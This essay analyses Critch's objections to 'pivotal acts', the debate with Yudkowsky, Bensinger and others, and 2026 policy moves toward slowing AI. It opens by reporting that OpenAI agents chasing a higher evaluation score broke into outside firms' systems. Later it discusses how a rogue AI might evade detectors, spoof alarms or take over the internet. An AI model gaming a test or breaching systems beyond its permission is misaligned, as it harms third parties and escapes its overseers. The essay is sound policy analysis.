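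In a July accident, AI agents at OpenAI that were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own model training, and Altman said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government that same week to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Much as Critch had recommended, they asked an outside authority for help instead of planning to restrain their rivals themselves.

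In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all publicly backed him within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Together with Amodei, they spoke for the four biggest AI laboratories. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

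But these men were rivals in the same industry, and some of the most powerful people outside it remained unconvinced. Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he would regard the calls for a slowdown as an election-season stunt or an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

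Some people who favour regulation were also distrustful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. Critch's proposal depends on outsiders believing the companies that show them the evidence, and those companies have a lot of money at stake.

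The September statements did not lead to a statute. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that this work had begun. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws.

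Members of Congress moved further. In June a bipartisan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By 4 December there were three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). What persuaded the bills' sponsors is less clear. In September Berkowitz had pointed to public fear of AI, the unpopularity of data centres and the approaching midterm elections, so a lab's demonstration was at most part of the reason.

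None of the three proposals had become law, but the government already had some influence over releases. One of the proposals, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A White House body, the SI Force, had also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A later administration could drop such arrangements more easily than it could repeal a statute.

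Eight months after Mythos Preview, outsiders were paying far more attention, but Congress had passed no law that would let a regulator stop a dangerous project. This doesn't prove the pessimists right, because a major statute was never likely to pass that quickly. But a law could still come too late. In September Amodei worried that a swarm like OpenAI's, if more capable and no better aligned, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, another of the three proposals, would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not apply until mid-2028. Suppose Bensinger's period began in September 2026, when OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. The measures would then start about three years before the period ended if it lasted five years, but most of a year after it ended if it lasted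 only one.

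## Who should be able to shut AI projects down

Critch wants somebody to be able to shut down dangerous AI by force. In Part 3 of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he separates two ideas. Idea A, which he labels "Alright", is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that knock out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. His examples of an emergency are an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. Idea B, which he labels "Bad", is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such weapons.

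Critch supports Idea A because a weapon aimed at hardware does less collateral damage than explosives or mass brainwashing. He opposes Idea B because of his earlier worries about racing and fear, and because invading other people's property is dangerous. Using an AGI adds to the danger, he argues, because it may be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers don't understand. He sees the same risk even if the AGI only recommends the attack. An AGI that was secretly seeking power would have good reason to recommend it, since destroying every other project would remove the AIs most able to stop it.

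A government could avoid that problem by having human engineers build the pulse weapons. But Idea A involves more coercion than the word "humanity" suggests. An irresponsible nation is unlikely to agree to have its data centres destroyed, and a particular government or alliance would have to hold the weapons. Critch rules out AGI companies but doesn't say who should be able to shut projects down.

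An engineer who commented on the post gave a practical reason to doubt that a company could do it. Machines that seek out and melt GPUs don't exist, so even a brilliant AGI would need a factory to make them, and the factory would need machinery that doesn't exist either. Ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage, and some took a year during it. The first designs would fail, the project would cost billions, and employees would talk. The engineer expected competitors and governments to notice long before anything worked. A very capable AGI might speed this up more than the engineer expected, but a state would at least have less need to hide the factory.

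### One act or many

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch explains how humanity might get the benefits of a pivotal act without one. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world in which the danger from unsafe AGI has fallen greatly, by whatever means. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. He admits the example needs many more details and asks readers to assume it would be enough.

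If one institution imposed the whole system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. Critch would call it a pivotal process if one company designed the emitters, another built them, and several states each installed them on their own territory, even if the hardware were identical.

Critch thinks the process is safer because it can happen piece by piece instead of changing the world all at once. He also thinks it is easier, because nobody has to fear that one group is about to transform the world alone, and no laboratory has to recruit people who think like "villains". He takes that term from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He concedes that outcomes are usually harder to reach through many actors, and he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

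Building the system gradually would let people find mistakes before they copied them everywhere. It would also leave some countries without emitters for years, and a rogue AI might need only one such country. So whether the gradual process is safer overall depends on how soon the danger arrives.

In the discussion around *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, Wentworth said that Critch had listed the problems with a unilateral act but hadn't shown that they were as bad as the problem of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was ignoring the harm that intending such an act does before anyone carries it out. Wentworth replied that even counting that harm, aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude". That is a very strong claim, because two orders of magnitude is a factor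 of 100, so even if the unilateral plan were certain to work, the multilateral one would have at most a 1% chance.

Wentworth offered no calculation, but he cited gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though its risks are much easier to explain than those of AGI. A year later, in a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his pessimism because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI work, though he still didn't expect a ban. In May 2025, a US executive order restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which weakens his example a little, but the order is far from a worldwide ban.

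### Why Yudkowsky thought a weak act would fail

Critch quotes approvingly Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that no pivotal act is both safe and weak. Preventing everyone else from building AGI takes a lot of power, and an AI that powerful isn't safe merely because of its limitations. Yudkowsky's example of a weak act is having GPT-4 post well-sourced arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI. Stopping a single lab wouldn't be enough either, because an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

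Critch sees this as a reason not to let any one actor attempt the whole job. Yudkowsky concludes instead that somebody must align an AI powerful enough to do it, because other people with roughly equal power don't want the problem solved.

But Yudkowsky's argument covers only what one actor can do against opposition. If a hundred governments each closed the dangerous projects on their own territory, together they would achieve something no single weak act could, and none of them would need an AGI. They would need to agree, so his argument works against a pivotal process only if we add the premise that nobody else will act in time. The argument for forcible shutdown is missing the same premise.

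### The authority each plan needs

Yudkowsky also objected to the immune system itself. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and monitor every computer. He asked what violence it would use against countries that refused, whether its drones would kill political leaders who resisted, and whether it would stay friendly to its own citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's proposal sounded milder because it was vague.

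This is a fair criticism of the example. Someone has to decide which AIs count as rogue, and someone has to act when a country refuses to cooperate. Whether that takes a dictatorship depends largely on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs. If it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors do on reactors and enrichment plants. Bensinger expects an ordinary personal computer will eventually be enough, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. A commenter who debated this with him thought governments would always have much stronger AI than individuals and could contain a home-made AGI after someone built it.

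Other readers doubted that the network would work. When one reader argued that engineers can make a simple device practically impossible to hack by giving it fixed code and very few inputs, another replied that a detector of rogue AI can't be so simple, because it has to read data from many other machines and receive updates as AI changes. A rogue AI could suppress the alarm, move to shielded computers, or send a false signal that an emitter had fired. If the emitters are explosive warheads, as one reader supposed, a false alarm about an AI in China or Russia could also trigger a missile strike on that country. Letting each state control only the emitters in its own territory would reduce that danger, but the irresponsible nation in Critch's example could then leave its emitters off.

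A laboratory that acted alone would have to solve the same problem of lasting control. In the discussion with Wentworth, a commenter asked what the AGI team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that governments would treat the team as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories, so the team would have to be able to defeat every army and then govern the world or win over those who do. The pivotal act was supposed to postpone the need for a fully aligned superintelligence, but the commenter doubted that an AI capable of all this would be much easier to make safe. The reply was that melting GPUs once wouldn't be a pivotal act, because the act would also have to keep new ones from appearing, perhaps through long-lived machines that kept destroying them. The commenter expected people to get round that by building chips the machines didn't recognise.

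Yudkowsky's questions about violence and friendliness are at least as awkward for such a laboratory as for a coalition of states. He wasn't arguing that a company would be the better ruler. When Critch proposed Idea A, Yudkowsky answered that it sounded "obviously impossible in real life", but that if Critch managed it, he would doff his hat "in amazement" and change how he spoke about pivotal acts. He suggested first getting gain-of-function research banned, which he considered vastly simpler. The two men seem to agree that a public shutdown capability would be excellent, but they disagree about whether anyone can create one.

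### Bensinger's case for keeping acts in the search

Bensinger didn't mind adding processes to the list of options, and said that people should choose a process if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed. He objected to considering only processes, for four reasons:

- He guessed that something local and sudden would prove necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting GPUs.
- The problem was already so hard that he didn't want to rule out any options.
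- Plans with many steps and participants might resemble Rube Goldberg machines, with so many parts that nobody could see which one was supposed to save the world, or spot its flaws.
- Committees might delay or spoil a project that would otherwise have worked.

The last reason rests on his belief that careful developers will already be slower than careless ones, so each additional approval would either make them too late or tempt them to skip safety work. He accused Critch of blurring two meanings of "safer". When the US drug regulator blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that faulty tests could cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that never attempts a pivotal act is less likely to destroy the world itself, but the world may be more likely to end some other way.

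That is a good objection to assuming that caution does no harm. It doesn't show that slow approval is the bigger danger here, because a faulty test harms far fewer people than a faulty attempt to take control of the world's computers.

Bensinger also offered a milder pivotal act, a variant of Yudkowsky's uploading example. Thousands of very fast emulations of the best thinkers would keep track of AGI projects around the world and intervene "in a more surgical way" before anything dangerous happened. This would be much less destructive than melting every GPU, but one private organisation would still police everyone else's research. Rivals would have less reason to fear losing all their hardware, but they would still have about as much reason to fear losing control. One commenter also doubted that AI would produce such emulations before it became dangerous, because the work would probably require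 experiments on human brains.

### Gradual and sudden change

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Bensinger more fundamentally. He had proposed dropping the term "pivotal act" and compared AI safety to the many layers of protection in a nuclear plant. He accepted that heroics sometimes work, since a SWAT team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut down the reactor would have prevented the disaster. But he thought most safety comes from other sources, and that looking for pivotal acts makes people overlook small changes that add up, such as a programme that persuades a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

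Critch preferred to look for forces that push the whole field in a good direction, such as profit, professional culture and useful mathematics. Companies, for example, may want aligned AI because it works better. He claimed that such forces could become strong without any event that people recognised as decisive at the time, but not that they would be sufficient.

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit (2022) describes the opposing picture as a "Discrete World". In this picture, AI is either weak, making it harmless but no help with alignment, or strong, so that it could help but kills people by default. Actions are likewise either weak or pivotal, and safety methods that work on weak AI fail when AI becomes strong. Someone who believes this sees little use in gradual improvement. Kulveit suspected that Bensinger and others at MIRI generally expected sharp breaks, and that this led them to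 find arguments for breaks in one area after another.

Bensinger denied having any such general rule. He said that some things change smoothly and others don't, and that nobody expects a washing machine to be continuous with a chariot. He thought AGI would have kinds of reasoning that the models of 2022 lacked, so their smooth progress was weak evidence about AGI. He also rejected Kulveit's suggestion that pessimists like pivotal acts because such acts are gambles, saying a pivotal act was more like a specific key for a specific lock.

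They were partly arguing about different things. Even if AI improves smoothly, it may do so faster than institutions can respond, and a sudden intervention could still be necessary. If AGI arrives abruptly, years of gradual work on monitoring and law could still determine who is able to intervene. Critch's process depends more on having enough time than on AI improving smoothly.

### Giving the power back

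If a small group carries out a pivotal act, it might then decide everyone else's future. Soares addressed this worry in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He agreed that no small group should determine the future, and he applied this to governments and nations as well as companies. He pointed out that it would have been a tragedy if the ancient Romans had been able to fix their morality in place forever, and that people today are surely wrong about important things too. He therefore argued that the group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some healthy process in which humanity can keep learning.

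Bensinger wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a fire department isn't a government, but it should put out the fire before everyone votes on how to fight fires.

The comparison supports Critch at least as much. Fire departments can break down doors because the public gave them that authority beforehand, with rules about when they may use it. That is close to Idea A. A company that acted without such authority would be more like a neighbour who secretly prepared to break down doors on their own judgment.

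Soares's answer is more about what the group should want than about what would make it keep its promise. Anyone strong enough to stop every AGI project on Earth could also refuse to give up power, or keep finding reasons why the emergency wasn't over. A coalition could abuse such power too, but its members could restrain one another to some extent.

### States in place of laboratories

Within a year of mocking the immune system, Yudkowsky was calling for a policy that needs a powerful international authority. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), written for *Time*, he demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted the United States to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage, and he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

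This was his own proposal, but by 2024 MIRI had made an international halt its main policy goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of 2024's most advanced GPUs without international monitoring. That limit is the kind of detail he had asked Critch for.

In Critch's terms, a halt agreed by many states would be a pivotal process. Most of his objections to a pivotal act by a laboratory don't apply to it. States already have inspectors and soldiers, so they don't need to fill a research company with people willing to attack competitors. Nobody has to trust an AGI, because the halt comes before one exists. If the limits bind everyone, nobody has to fear that someone else will win. Countries outside the agreement would still be afraid, and might hide their projects or rush to finish them before they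 could be bombed. Critch can't easily object to all use of force, since Idea A allows it against an irresponsible nation, but a strike on a nuclear power could cause a war far worse than any fight between companies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states rely on deterrence. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that it already describes the great powers' situation.

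Critch's argument about racing partly reverses when states threaten to sabotage any leading project. A laboratory that plans to shut down other projects by force makes winning the race more valuable, but the threat of sabotage makes it less valuable, because the leader can expect to lose its data centres before it can use its AGI. His argument about fear applies almost unchanged. A state that expects sabotage may disperse its computers, bury them, or strike first, and rivals who can't see how far a project has got may attack too early or too late. The sabotage is also forcible by his definition, and nobody has consented to it.

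Sabotage may also achieve little. The obvious precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Two governments that knew their target in detail probably built it, yet it destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges, according to the estimate cited by the engineer who commented on Critch's post. Sabotage on that scale delays a project, and it becomes part of a pivotal process only if states use the delay to reach an agreement.

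The original idea still attracts interest. A 2025 LessWrong post by Otto Barten, "We should think about the pivotal act again", offers what he calls a better version. In 2023 Barten had argued that aligning one AI doesn't make the world safe while others can still build an unaligned one, and that regulation is needed to prevent this if laboratories won't carry out a pivotal act. Critch accepts the first point. How far his objections applied to a revised act would depend mostly on who carried it out. All of them would still apply if a company planned it alone, however gentle the enforcement. If governments openly authorised it beforehand, the worries about racing and secret intentions would weaken, but an AGI that enforced the ban could still be deceptive.

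### What Critch has said since

Replying to a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch described a trade-off between doing as much good as possible alone and preserving the boundaries and norms of consent that let people cooperate. He thought technical ability mainly helps people do good alone, while political ability mainly helps them preserve those boundaries and norms. He returned to the subject in August 2022 in an essay on how effective altruists treat boundaries, which links to both of his posts on pivotal acts.

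In May 2023 Critch listed his priorities for reducing existential risk from AI as "more empathy, more unification of concerns, and less vilification of OpenAI". That post links to the 2022 sequel, and the priorities fit it well. A pivotal process needs companies, governments and people with different worries about AI to work together, which is harder if some of them see the leading laboratory as a villain. But a company may deserve some of the suspicion, and outsiders who are too generous will supervise it badly.

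His later writing moved further from the idea that one invention could make the world safe. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argued that technical safety research doesn't help humanity automatically, because its effects depend on how people use it. Later that year, explaining why he had gone to work on AI for healthcare, he described the danger of "industrial dehumanization", in which an AI-run economy gradually stops meeting human needs even though developers have kept their AI under control. Pulse emitters would be little use against that, because there would be no rogue project to disable.
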